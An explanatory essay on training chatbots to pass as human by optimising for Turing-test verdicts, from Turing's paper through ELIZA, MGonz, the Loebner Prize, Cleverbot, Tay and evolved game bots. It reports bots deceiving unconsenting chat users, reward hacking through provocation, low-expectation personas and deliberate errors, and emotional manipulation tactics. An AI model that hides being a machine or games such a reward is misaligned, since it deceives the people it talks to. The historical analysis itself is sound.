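# Training an AI to pass as human, with the Turing test as objective and online conversation as the signal

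## The imitation game and the proposal to train on its verdicts

In the Turing test, a judge has a text conversation and must then say whether the other party is a person or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the first version in 1950 and called it the imitation game. Programmers can use the judges' verdicts to improve a program, though most people think of the test as an exam that a program passes or fails. The proposal is to train a program on such verdicts by letting it talk to people in chat rooms and forums, recording whether they take it for a person, and repeatedly changing it so that they do so more often. The hope is that the program will learn to pass as human or, more ambitiously, become intelligent along the way.

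### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question of whether machines can think. Turing argued that answering it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking a Gallup poll, so he soon replaced the question with a game.

Turing first describes the game with three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, knows them only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is which. C may ask anything. The answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that C can't judge by their voices. A tries to make C guess wrong. If C asks about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help,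 because A can say the same thing.

Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play, which compares two error rates. Suppose interrogators pick the wrong player in 35 out of 100 games when a man pretends to be the woman. The machine does as well as the man if they pick wrongly in about 35 out of 100 games when it plays his part. The paper sets no pass mark, so an experimenter who wants one has to run the man-woman games as well.

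Turing's paper leaves some doubt about what the machine pretends to be. Read literally, the machine pretends to be a woman, since it takes the part of A while a woman still plays B. A few pages later, Turing restates the question with a man playing B, and gender no longer matters. Sterrett (2020), in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, holds that Turing's paper contains two distinct tests, one famous and one neglected. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, also lists them separately, and says that in the standard reading today, a computer pretends to be human and gender plays no part.

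Turing proposed a three-party test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Many later experiments use a simpler two-party test, in which the judge talks to one partner and classifies it. Both can be scored by the judged-human rate, the share of conversations in which the judge takes the machine for the person. In a three-party test, a judge who guessed at random would produce a rate of 50 per cent, so at that level the judge cannot tell machine from person. In a two-party test, 50 per cent has no such meaning, because judges also mistake people for machines. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, cites an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4, a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue it), for human in 49.7 per cent of games.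 They took real people for human in only 66 per cent, so GPT-4 passed as human less often than people did, even though its rate was close to 50 per cent.

### The forecast is a different thing

Turing's paper sets no pass mark for the game, but it contains a prediction that is easy to mistake for one. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least three times in ten.

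Turing's 70 per cent figure is a prediction about the computers of roughly the year 2000. A machine could fulfil it by fooling interrogators three times in ten and still fall short in the imitation game itself, if men playing the same role fooled them four times in ten. Wellyanto and colleagues also distinguish this prediction from the game's criterion for success.

Two of Turing's passing remarks matter more for training than his forecast does. The first is a sample exchange in which the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, when the correct answer is 105721. A person might make that mistake, and a machine that always gave the correct total in a millisecond would lose the game immediately. The second is the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing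 called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did manage to play the game well.

Turing also granted that the machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a man. He thought it unlikely that this made much difference, declined to go into the theory of the game, and assumed that the best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give. It is reasonable to set this possibility aside for an occasional test, but it becomes a serious concern when the test results drive training, because training finds whatever strategy works, whether or not it produces natural answers.

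### The child machine

At the end of the paper Turing asks how to produce a program that plays the game. He writes about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimates that at this rate some sixty workers might finish it by hand in fifty years, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket." He wants a quicker method, and suggests writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hopes that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

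Turing did not expect anyone to get a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it, while evolution depends on chance mutations.

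He also described teaching a machine by reward and punishment. The machine would be built so that whatever it did shortly before a punishment signal became less likely to happen again, and whatever it did before a reward signal became more likely. He had taught a few things to a machine of his own this way, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also recognised that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed." The machine would therefore need other channels through which the teacher could tell it things directly.

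Turing did not quite propose to train a machine on the verdicts of the imitation game. He meant the teaching as preparation for the game, but in his scheme an experimenter does the selecting, watches the machine learn, and can reason about what went wrong. The interrogator in the game only says which player is which. Replacing the experimenter with interrogators is a further step, and it has a serious drawback because it replaces an informed teacher with a stranger who answers one yes-or-no question.

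### Four terms from machine learning

A *training signal* is a measured quantity that someone tries to increase by changing a program. For a spam filter, the signal might be the share of messages it sorts correctly. After each batch of messages, the training procedure slightly adjusts the filter's internal numbers in the direction that would have sorted more of that batch correctly. A program that works by such adjustable numbers is called a model.

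Evolutionary methods keep many variants of a program at once and score each with a *fitness function* to determine which survive. Suppose there are 100 versions of a chat program and each has ten conversations. A version's fitness is the number of partners, from zero to ten, who took it for a person. Without any information about why a version did badly, the procedure deletes the worst 90, copies the best ten with small random changes until there are 100 again, and repeats.

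Reinforcement learning usually involves one model, and the score that training raises is its *reward*. The model receives 1 if the judge says "human" after a conversation and 0 if the judge says "machine". Training then makes the model's replies in the rewarded conversations slightly more probable. Turing proposed teaching a machine with both rewards and punishments, but this procedure uses only rewards.

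A *model judge*, or discriminator, is a model trained to give the verdict in place of a person. Engineers might train it on thousands of chat transcripts, labeled to show which ones a machine wrote. It can then read a new transcript and return a score, such as 0.8 for "probably a person". Engineers can also train the imitator and the judge against each other, so that each improves as the other does. Hernández-Orallo describes this arrangement, which some researchers call "Turing learning", and several 2026 papers apply a reward of this kind to language models.

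### The proposal in its online form

The best-known description of the online project is in the physicist David Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. Deutsch asks the reader to imagine a vast collaborative project on the internet in which an AI sharpens its thinking in conversations with human judges until it becomes an artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks this would fail, because he sees no reason why a program that keeps a judge unsure for longer should be closer to being a person.

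Supporters are harder to find, and they left little behind. A commenter under a February 2000 story on the technology site Slashdot recalled a bot he had written about five years earlier for IRC, a network where strangers chatted by text in shared channels. The bot matched patterns in what people typed and sent back stock replies. He had thought of using a genetic algorithm to score each pattern-and-reply pair and make the best ones "breed". He only considered this, and he conceded that such a program could never pass the Turing test.

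Boing Boing's *Unwilling proctors for Turing Tests*, a blog post of 9 June 2002, proposes writing software that generates a million possibly intelligent programs, runs them all, picks the most intelligent, uses those as the starting points for another million, and repeats the process. To identify the most intelligent, the programs would impersonate human participants on IRC, while a supervising process waited for someone to ask "Goddammit, are you a bot?" and then terminated the program in question. The people in the channels would become examiners without having agreed to it. The post is two paragraphs long, reports no experiment and ends with the word "Discuss". It is unclear how seriously the writer meant the proposal.

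The fullest account of the proposal is a short story in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. A student, Annalisa Mor, writes software agents that fill mailboxes, chat rooms and message boards with messages meant to pass as human. Each agent measures how long it lasts before somebody deletes it, filters it out as spam or kicks it off the channel, and that time is its fitness to spawn the next generation. Mor argues, reasonably, that evolutionary methods work well when a computer can judge success for itself, but that no computer can judge intelligence, so she needs people, whose judgement is expensive. She avoids the expense by using people's reactions without asking their permission.

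The idea therefore comes from a critic who states it clearly, a commenter who toyed with part of it, a blogger who may have been joking, and a character in a story. This is little serious support, but it doesn't show whether the idea would work.

### What has to be true for it to work

Training this way requires many verdicts. In the Boing Boing scheme, each of a million programs needs at least one conversation before anyone can choose among them, so a hundred generations would take at least a hundred million conversations. Wellyanto and colleagues mention an online guessing game by Jannai and colleagues in which over 1.5 million players held two-minute chats with a person or a bot. That experiment is enormous by the standards of the field, but at one chat per player it would provide enough conversations for only one generation. A program that can already hold a conversation when training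 starts would presumably need far fewer. But Turing's limit still applies, and a verdict of "human" or "machine" carries at most one bit of information, however long the chat.

The verdicts must also be valid, meaning that they must track how human-like the program is. Hernández-Orallo points out that when an imitator fools a judge, the imitator may be good, the judge may be bad, or both. The Slashdot commenter wrote his bot in two hours, and although some people on IRC noticed at once that something was wrong with it, others talked to it for hours. People on an open channel also haven't agreed to judge anything. The Boing Boing rule counts the absence of an accusation in a program's favor, but the surest way to avoid being accused of being a bot is to say nothing, so a million programs under that rule might well evolve to stay silent.

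A pass-or-fail verdict is also an insensitive measure. Early in training, every variant may be so bad that every judge unmasks it in the first line. All the variants then score zero, which gives no basis for selecting among them. Later, noise can hide small improvements. If one variant fools 30 per cent of judges and another 31 per cent, it takes roughly 17,000 conversations with each before the difference is twice its own standard error, whereas a gap of ten points would need only about 170. A finer measure would help, and Hernández-Orallo has argued since 2000, for separate reasons related to measurement, that tests of machine intelligence should be gradual. Survival time, as in the short story, is one such measure, but it is useful only if longer survival indicates a better program, which Deutsch denies.

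Which assumption seems weakest in most statements of the idea is a matter of taste, but transfer is the one that past results count against.

Transfer means that a program which gets better at winning verdicts also gets better at what its makers wanted, instead of picking up tricks. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest in which human judges chatted with programs and their verdicts decided who won cash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people on all sides conceded that entrants designed their programs solely to win the prize for the year's best competitor, with no thought that their strategies would lead to a program able to pass the Turing test. Those human designers knew the difference between winning the prize and passing the test, but an automatic procedure uses only the score. Engineers call it reward hacking when a program raises its measured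 reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure. The short story has an example of this. Mor's creation talks in breathless, gushing torrents, and she explains that an angry person is much harder to tell from a foul-mouthed program.

How much transfer the proposal needs depends on which of its two goals is meant. If the goal is to pass as human, the judged-human rate is nearly the goal itself, and the skill only has to carry over to new judges and longer conversations. If the goal is intelligence, as it was for Boing Boing's million programs and Deutsch's imagined project, the rate is a proxy and can reward the wrong behavior. For example, training on verdicts would teach a program to get Turing's sum wrong. Hernández-Orallo repeats an old complaint that the test measures "humanity" and not intelligence.

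Wellyanto and colleagues report that judges took GPT-4.5, a later language model, for human in 73 per cent of games when its instructions gave it a persona to play, and that such results depend strongly on the instructions. Instructions don't change the model's weights, so in practice, too, the judged-human rate can rise a long way without the model learning anything.

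## Chatbots tested and taught by internet users before language models

Programmers were raising the judged-human rate by hand long before anyone could do it by writing instructions for a language model. From the 1960s onwards, they wrote chatbots, programs that hold a typed conversation, and had students, strangers on computer networks and contest judges talk to them. Some people took these bots for human, in one case for an hour and a half. A few of the bots also learned from the people they talked to. As far as published accounts show, nobody made a bot that changed automatically according to whether a person judged it human.

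### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s. In its best-known script, the program plays a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that he chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking.

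ELIZA works from a list of keywords, about 50 in the largest version Weizenbaum had tried, and each keyword can have a rank. The program reads a sentence from left to right, swaps pronouns as it goes ("my" becomes "your" and "you" becomes "I"), and picks the keyword with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind.

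Each keyword has patterns for splitting up the sentence, and each pattern has templates for a reply. Suppose someone types "You are very helpful." The program swaps "You" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful". It first tries a pattern that requires the words "I remind you of", which doesn't match. It then tries one that requires only "I are", which matches and leaves "very helpful". The template puts "What makes you think I am" in front of those words, and ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time this pattern matches, the program uses the next template in the list, so it takes a while to repeat itself.

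When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes a reply it saved earlier. Whenever "my" is the top keyword in a sentence, the program makes an extra reply from that sentence and saves it. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the patient says near the beginning that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program used the saved reply because it found no keyword in "Bullies", although the question looks like insight.

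Weizenbaum reports that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and he calls this a striking form of Turing's test. His report is anecdotal, since he doesn't say how many such subjects there were or what he had told them beforehand. Some judges in recent experiments have still taken ELIZA for a person. He did see what a proper experiment would need to examine, asking how a script could keep people believing for a long time, how an experimenter could make the program worse in controlled steps, and how much depended on what the subject heard at the start. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research into how people interpret machines, but never did the research.

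Conversations could change ELIZA only if a person edited its script, which anyone could do by typing "EDIT" before carrying on talking. Weizenbaum recommended starting with a modest script and letting it grow with experience. He named the program after the heroine of *Pygmalion* because a "teacher" could keep improving its speech. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how Shrager and an MIT archivist found the original code among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021, along with many unknown conversations, a lot of which Weizenbaum had edited by hand.

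Weizenbaum also hoped that a later version would talk with many people and learn something from each of them. He saw that his script stood in the way, because it was designed to conceal that the program understood nothing, while a program that learns from its partner has to reveal what it has misunderstood so that the partner can correct it. Training on verdicts faces the same obstacle, because rewarding a program for passing as human discourages it from asking questions that expose its ignorance and may lead to a verdict that it is a machine.

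In 1962, four years before the ELIZA paper, Weizenbaum described what amounts to a fitness function in a short magazine article about a program that plays the board game gomoku. In a passage that Shrager quotes, he says that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is out to fool people, and that the programmer's success is the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on. Fooling 10 per cent of them for an hour would score the same as fooling 60 per cent for ten minutes. Weizenbaum meant this as a dig at his field, but it is a finer measure than pass or fail, and the most notorious conversation that any imitation of ELIZA ever had would have scored well on it.

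### MGonz

In 1987 Mark Humphrys, an undergraduate at University College Dublin, wrote his own version of ELIZA and replaced the sympathetic therapist with somebody rude, nosy and unpredictable. The program answered "ok" by saying that it was not ok at all, and "yes" by saying that it didn't believe that. His fellow students preferred this version to the usual therapist, but they knew they were typing to a program.

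Humphrys (2008), in *How my program passed the Turing Test*, describes how he got around that. In February 1989 he connected the program, now called MGonz, to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities. A utility could answer messages for a user who had logged out, and Humphrys had it fetch the answers from MGonz. Strangers who messaged him while he was logged out chatted with the bot and had no reason to expect one.

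Several people stumbled on MGonz and backed off after a few lines, but on 2 May 1989 someone at Drake University in Iowa argued with it for an hour and a half. He noticed that it kept repeating the same replies, asked whether two people were using the account, and complained that his partner sounded "like a goddamn robot that repeats everything". His best guess was that Humphrys had stock phrases on some sort of control, and he never supposed that nobody was there. He spent most of the conversation defending his sex life, and took back part of an earlier boast when MGonz repeated an insulting question.

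Luck played a large part in this. MGonz first brought up sex because the word "there" matched a list of sex words. Later, when the man was getting suspicious and demanded something new, "new" matched a list of holiday words and the program answered that Paris was a beautiful city. He took this as a sign that someone had finally typed something different. The script also had lines complaining about being a computer, but by chance none of them came up.

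Humphrys says the conversation, the best one he had, counts as a pass "depending on how one defines the rules". Nobody asked the man for a verdict, so Humphrys infers it from the fact that the man kept arguing. An automatic trainer would have had to make the same inference, and the result would have depended on its rule. A rule based on survival time, like the one in the short story about Annalisa Mor, would have ranked MGonz at the top of its generation. Boing Boing's rule might have eliminated it when the word "robot" appeared.

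Humphrys credits the success to profanity, relentless aggression, prying questions and surprise. He has some evidence on surprise, because other people talked to much the same program after being warned. His friends' conversations were short and bland. When versions of MGonz later went up on the web, where visitors knew what it was, one of them typed "you are simply responding to stimuli" three times and then called it a defective program. These were different people in different circumstances, so it isn't a controlled comparison, but the replies had hardly changed and the conversations had. (Humphrys concedes in a line that some people may find the surprise unethical.)

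MGonz learned nothing from this. Humphrys saved the log, but the program answered each message separately and had no memory even within a conversation. He could also insert his own replies from another computer, and once did so to baffle a friend. Anyone training a bot on network conversations would have to rule out such human replies, or the bot would get credit for what a person typed.

### The Loebner Prize

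Judges in a Turing test contest know that some of their conversation partners are machines and must identify them. Hugh Loebner funded a prize for such a contest, which was first held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Shieber (1994), who was a referee, gives a critical account of it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

The organisers wanted judges with no special knowledge of computers and recruited ten through a newspaper advertisement. They thought that no program had a chance in an open conversation, so they limited each program and human participant to one announced topic. They also forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Equipment failures removed two of the four human participants, which left six programs and two people. Each judge had about seven minutes with each.

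The judges then ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The average rank decided the prize, and the organisers kept the lines for information only. A ranking is more useful to a trainer than a yes-or-no verdict because it can distinguish a bad program from a slightly better one even when the judges recognise both as machines.

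Joseph Weintraub's program won the $1,500 prize with the topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges put it on the human side of the line. Two judges did the same for a program about troubled relationships, and one for a simulated seven-year-old. Altogether that makes 8 mistakes in 60 judgements about programs, or 13 per cent. (The Computer History Museum has an account in which four programs fooled somebody, while Shieber's count gives three.)

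Some judges also mistook a person, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. She talked about Shakespeare, and at least one judge thought that no human would know so much about him. Shieber counts three judges who made this mistake, while the museum and Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, both count two. According to an article on the website Gigamonkeys, the interviewers had picked Clay for her extensive knowledge of Shakespeare. If Shieber's count is right, the judges took people for machines in 3 of 20 judgements, or 15 per cent, about as often as they took machines for people.

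These mistakes were linked, because the organisers had told the judges that at least two partners were human, and after the equipment failed there were exactly two. A judge who labelled Clay a machine therefore had to label a program human to follow the instructions. Shieber thinks this may explain one or two of the errors, which is significant because the winner became famous with only five votes.

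People were still sounding like machines ten years later. *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (de Aenlle, 2001) reports that a human participant in the 2001 contest replied "I need oil", and that one judge wondered whether the people were mimicking computers. In *Mind vs. Machine*, Christian (2011) describes travelling from Seattle to Brighton in 2009 as a human participant to try to seem more human than the programs.

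The Loebner Prize format moved closer to Turing's over the years. By 2006, a judge chatted with one person and one machine, and four judges held 25-minute conversations. Loebner had set aside $100,000 for a program that passed the full test, but nobody ever won it, so each year's prize went to the best entrant. The typical winner was a large script written by hand. Mitsuku, also called Kuki, won in 2013 and every year from 2016 to 2019. Bawagan (2021) says in Physics World that it runs on more than 350,000 rules, which the British programmer Steve Worswick wrote himself over 15 years.

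Rollo Carpenter, who won the contest in 2006, complained in MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006) that it didn't help entrants understand why they had failed, which made meaningful improvements difficult. They learned how they ranked against that year's rivals, but had to guess which lines had given their programs away.

### The boy from Ukraine

Weintraub had found a weakness in the 1991 rules. As Shieber points out, whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic, and this program's version of it was a string of non sequiturs. A judge could excuse ignored questions and nonsense as whimsy, and could take an apt reply as a sign of a person. When Shieber asked him how to unmask the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it would repeat it later, but the rules against trickery prohibited this.

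The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients. Critics explained this by saying that paranoid patients also give unresponsive answers. Shieber uses the term "PARRY's finesse" for this way of making unresponsive answers seem normal. Weizenbaum mocked the result by claiming that a typewriter with no computer attached was a model of an autistic patient, because it never responded.

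The best-known later example is Eugene Goostman, a bot by Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London, with judges who knew that they would be talking to machines. The university announced that Goostman had fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations, more than the 30 per cent it took to be Turing's threshold. Turing gave that figure as a forecast, not a pass mark, so Goostman at most fulfilled the forecast about fourteen years late. (Bawagan's article conflates this event with the Loebner Prize.)

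Critics also objected to the persona of the boy. Bawagan writes that the programmers seemed to know that judges would put bad grammar and gaps in knowledge down to his age and his English. The programmers can reply that a Ukrainian 13-year-old is a person, so perfectly imitating one would be imitating a human being. But then the fair comparison is with real Ukrainian boys writing in English, and a judge who has never chatted with one has only a vague idea of what to expect. I think this matters more for training than for a single contest. A training procedure that can vary the persona will tend to settle on people from whom judges expect very little, because that is easier than getting better at conversation.

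### Storing what people type

Rollo Carpenter, who had no academic training in artificial intelligence, collected his bots' replies from the public instead of writing them himself. His bot Jabberwacky and its successor, Cleverbot, talked to people who visited a website for fun and knew they were talking to a program. Joan, the program that won the 2006 Loebner Prize, was one of Jabberwacky's characters.

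According to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, Cleverbot keeps every conversation in a database. When a user types "How are you?", it finds the answers people gave when that question came up before, which may number in the tens of thousands. It then compares the words and phrases of the current conversation with those of the earlier ones and replies with the answer that seems to fit best. It also stores the user's next message, which it may use as a reply in someone else's conversation. The online version searched the database three times before each reply, and the version for contests searched it 42 times.

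According to MIT Technology Review, Carpenter had collected several million utterances by 2006 from nearly ten years of online chat, and he thought he needed at least ten times as many before the program could pass as intelligent. By 2011 Cleverbot had held about 65 million conversations. It fulfilled Weizenbaum's hope of a program that learns something from everyone it meets, but in a limited way, because it learned only what to say.

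In a transcript from the 2006 contest, Joan tells a judge that it is easy to be sure of things when you're 26, and a few lines later claims to be 9,432 years old. A person might type either sentence as a joke, but the two presumably came from different people, and nothing in the method keeps the bot's identity consistent from one line to the next. Joan also tells the judge, "You're a machine." It probably picked that up from its users, who must have typed it often.

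That line also shows that Carpenter's method, as the two articles describe it, doesn't train the bot on users' verdicts. When a user tells the bot that it is a machine, the bot stores the accusation like any other human utterance and may later use it on someone else. A bot trained on verdicts would instead become less likely to repeat whatever had provoked the accusation. Carpenter's program becomes more human-like as its stock of human sentences grows and it gets better at choosing among them. Neither article mentions any score for whether the user believed the bot was human.

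People judged Cleverbot in a Turing test at the Techniche festival in Guwahati, India, on 3 September 2011. Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011) describes 30 volunteers who each typed for four minutes with an unknown partner, half with Cleverbot and half with people. Cleverbot was rated 59.3 per cent human. The human participants were rated 63.3 per cent human, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Software tricks people into thinking it is human* (2011).

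Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test* says that voters rated how human the conversations seemed on a scale from 0 to 10, and that anything above 5 counted as a pass. On that account, Cleverbot's 59.3 per cent is an average rating of about 5.9 out of 10, against 6.3 for people, and we can't tell from it how many voters thought Cleverbot was a person. But Live Science wrote that Cleverbot had fooled 59 per cent of the people it talked to, and Physics Today also treated the figure as a share of people.

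The 1,334 votes are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Know Your Meme, citing New Scientist's report, says an audience watched the conversations on large screens and voted along with the participants, which is why there were so many votes. The audience could not ask questions. Many people were also voting on the same few conversations, about 15 with Cleverbot according to Physics Today or 30 according to Guinness, so one lucky exchange could have moved a lot of votes. Huma Shah, who was coordinating a series of Turing tests for the following year, asked whether the participants had ever met a chatbot before. Carpenter claimed that Cleverbot had passed the test or come very close, but he added that passing shows a program can imitate intelligence and doesn't prove that it has any.

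### Breeding replies, and Tay

A Slashdot commenter thought of breeding his IRC bot's replies, which would have added the step that Carpenter's method left out. He was commenting on JonahC's *Artificial Intelligence IRC Bots?* (2000), a story about a contest for bots that could converse on IRC. His scheme also used simple flags as a memory.

He planned to score single replies rather than whole programs, which yields more information per conversation. A conversation of fifty exchanges tests up to fifty replies, instead of giving one verdict on the bot. But he didn't define success for a single reply in his comment. A user may answer because the reply was good, or because it was so odd that they wanted to know what it meant. A user may also leave because of something the bot said ten lines earlier.

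The commenter also pointed out that most of the "judges" on IRC would not know they were talking to software and would give it the benefit of the doubt when it said something really stupid. He offered this as encouragement, but it is a problem for a genetic algorithm, because stupid replies that nobody punishes will survive alongside the good ones.

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, openly presented it as an AI with the manner of a young American, and told people that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within a day some users had got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it down. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to, which accounts for some of these messages, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from learning. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked.

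Users steered Tay by choosing what to send it. Nobody was voting on whether it was human, but such votes would give users another way to steer a chatbot. If a few hundred people agreed to vote "human" whenever a bot insulted someone, a program trained on their votes would learn to insult people.

### The tricks that worked

Provoking strong emotion helped bots pass as human on open networks, where nobody expected a bot. Humphrys thinks the most successful such bot was Jenny18, which Jake Kaufman ran on IRC in 2001 and 2002. It posed as a young woman looking for sexual conversation, and the logs show men who continued to the end without noticing that it was a bot. Humphrys argues that strong emotion stops people from asking whether they are talking to a person, and that privacy is essential because no contest judge would talk like that in front of the other judges. He also says that Jenny18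 contained even less artificial intelligence than ELIZA. Kaufman, whose background was in music, put his effort into the script. He told Humphrys that people mostly write short utterances, and he gave the bot 500 versions of "Huh?" and "I don't understand."

Chatbots needed different tactics with judges who expected to meet machines. The bot Elbot kept hinting that it was a machine. When a judge asked how it was, it said that it had poured milk over its breakfast instead of oil, and that the breakfast had rusted. IOL's *UK university holds AI test* reports that Elbot's creator, Fred Roberts, also had it try to dominate the conversation so that the judge would not raise subjects it couldn't handle. Smithsonian Magazine's *Are You Chatting With a Human or a Computer?* describes how Bruce Wilcox's wife Sue, a writer, made up a family, a home town and a list of likes and dislikes for his bot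 Rosette, which won the Loebner Prize in 2011. A bot with a biography like that is less likely than Joan to give its age as both 26 and 9,432 in the same conversation.

Worswick told Bawagan that one of his annoying jobs each year was to "dumb down" Mitsuku before the contest. If a judge asked for the population of Norway, an immediate answer of 5,385,300 would reveal that Mitsuku was a program, so he might add a pause and some typos and have it guess that the number was less than 10 million. Turing had anticipated this trick in his example of a slow, wrong addition.

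## Turning human verdicts into training updates

Steve Worswick could read a conversation in which Mitsuku's replies revealed that it was a bot and decide which of its rules to fix. An automatic procedure gets only the verdict and must use it to change the program. Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning can both do this with human judges, but they need very different numbers of conversations.

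### Breeding chatbots

An evolutionary algorithm repeats five steps: vary, converse, score, select and copy. A scripted bot might vary in its reply templates or the pause before an answer, and a language model in the wording of its instructions or in its weights. Each variant's fitness is its judged-human rate. Selection can be random, with each variant's chance proportional to its fitness (roulette-wheel selection), instead of keeping only the best few. A variant with a rate of 40 per cent then has twice the chance of one with 20 per cent, but the weaker one may still be copied, which is sensible when a low score could be bad luck.

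Copying often includes crossover, in which two survivors exchange parts. In *Evolutionary Sentence Combination for Chatterbots*, Vrajitoru and Ratkiewicz apply crossover to sentences. Their method finds the words that two stored sentences share in the same order, then swaps some of the other words. For example, "You don't have all the information" and "We have a situation that requires all of the resources" share "have", "all" and "the". Swapping only the openings produces two grammatical sentences, "We have all the information" and "You don't have a situation that requires all of the resources". Their fitness function counts the words that a new sentence shares with the user's latest message. It doesn't use human verdicts, so the computer can breed a reply while the user waits. Vrajitoru and Ratkiewicz were still experimenting with the method and hadn't added it to their online bots.

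### What one generation costs

A word count is free, while a verdict takes a person's time. Suppose a breeder wants to tell a bot with a judged-human rate of 50 per cent from one with 55 per cent. A common standard is to accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and to ask for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of verdicts needed for each bot is then

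n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 and 80 per cent. The answer is about 1,560. A hundred variants need about 156,000 conversations, which at five minutes each is 13,000 hours for one generation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write like particular internet users and tested it on 360 people, at a cost of about $2,880 for sessions of roughly half an hour. That is $16 an hour, so the breeder's bill would be about $208,000 per generation.

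Improvements are harder to detect when the starting bot is weak. Telling a 2 per cent pass rate from a 3 per cent pass rate takes about 3,800 verdicts for each variant, even though the second bot passes one and a half times as often as the first.

In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion thread about an essay by Deutsch, one commenter thought the scheme was unfeasible because people would have to test millions of candidate programs. Another replied that a fitness measure can be uncertain as long as it carries some information.

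The second commenter has a point, because a breeder doesn't need to be sure about any particular pair. Suppose the true rates of a hundred variants are spread around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each variant has only ten conversations. Luck then adds a spread of about 16 points. The ten best would score roughly 29 points above the average and really be about 2.6 points better. With 1,560 conversations each, the real gain would be about 8 points. The breeder would be paying for 156 times as many conversations to get about three times the gain, so it makes more sense to run many sloppy generations of 1,000 conversations, or 83 hours, each. (Some of the gain would be lost again, since most random changes make a program worse.)

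This doesn't help the weak bot, because at a 2 per cent pass rate about 82 of the hundred variants would get no "human" verdicts in their ten conversations.

### The evolved MirrorBot

The closest example of breeding bots for a Turing test comes from a video game, and the developers avoided the expense of training on human verdicts. In a contest called BotPrize, judges tried to tell human players from bots in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. Mihai Polceanu's MirrorBot won in 2012 and 2014. If a player doesn't shoot at it, MirrorBot treats that player as a possible judge, records the player's movements and replays them after a short delay.

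Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva, in *Optimising Humanness*, took twelve numbers that Polceanu had set by hand, such as how long the bot goes on imitating someone, and tuned them with a genetic algorithm. They kept 30 variants for 50 generations and replaced only the worst one each time. Each variant fought another bot, NizorBot, for one minute, and its fitness was

50 × kills − 5 × deaths + damage dealt − damage received ÷ 10

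No person supplied any part of this score. Mora and colleagues wanted a more aggressive bot, because MirrorBot sometimes just moved around its rival when a person would have reacted, and they got one. They used human judgement only after the breeding, when they watched several fights by each late candidate and picked the one that looked most human to them, which was not the one with the highest fitness.

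The researchers then had 61 visitors to a website watch seven 20-second videos of fights and say who was human. The evolved bot got 53 of a possible 122 votes and the original got 47. If the two were equally convincing, luck would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. Even a larger gap would not have shown whether the algorithm or the researchers' choice caused it.

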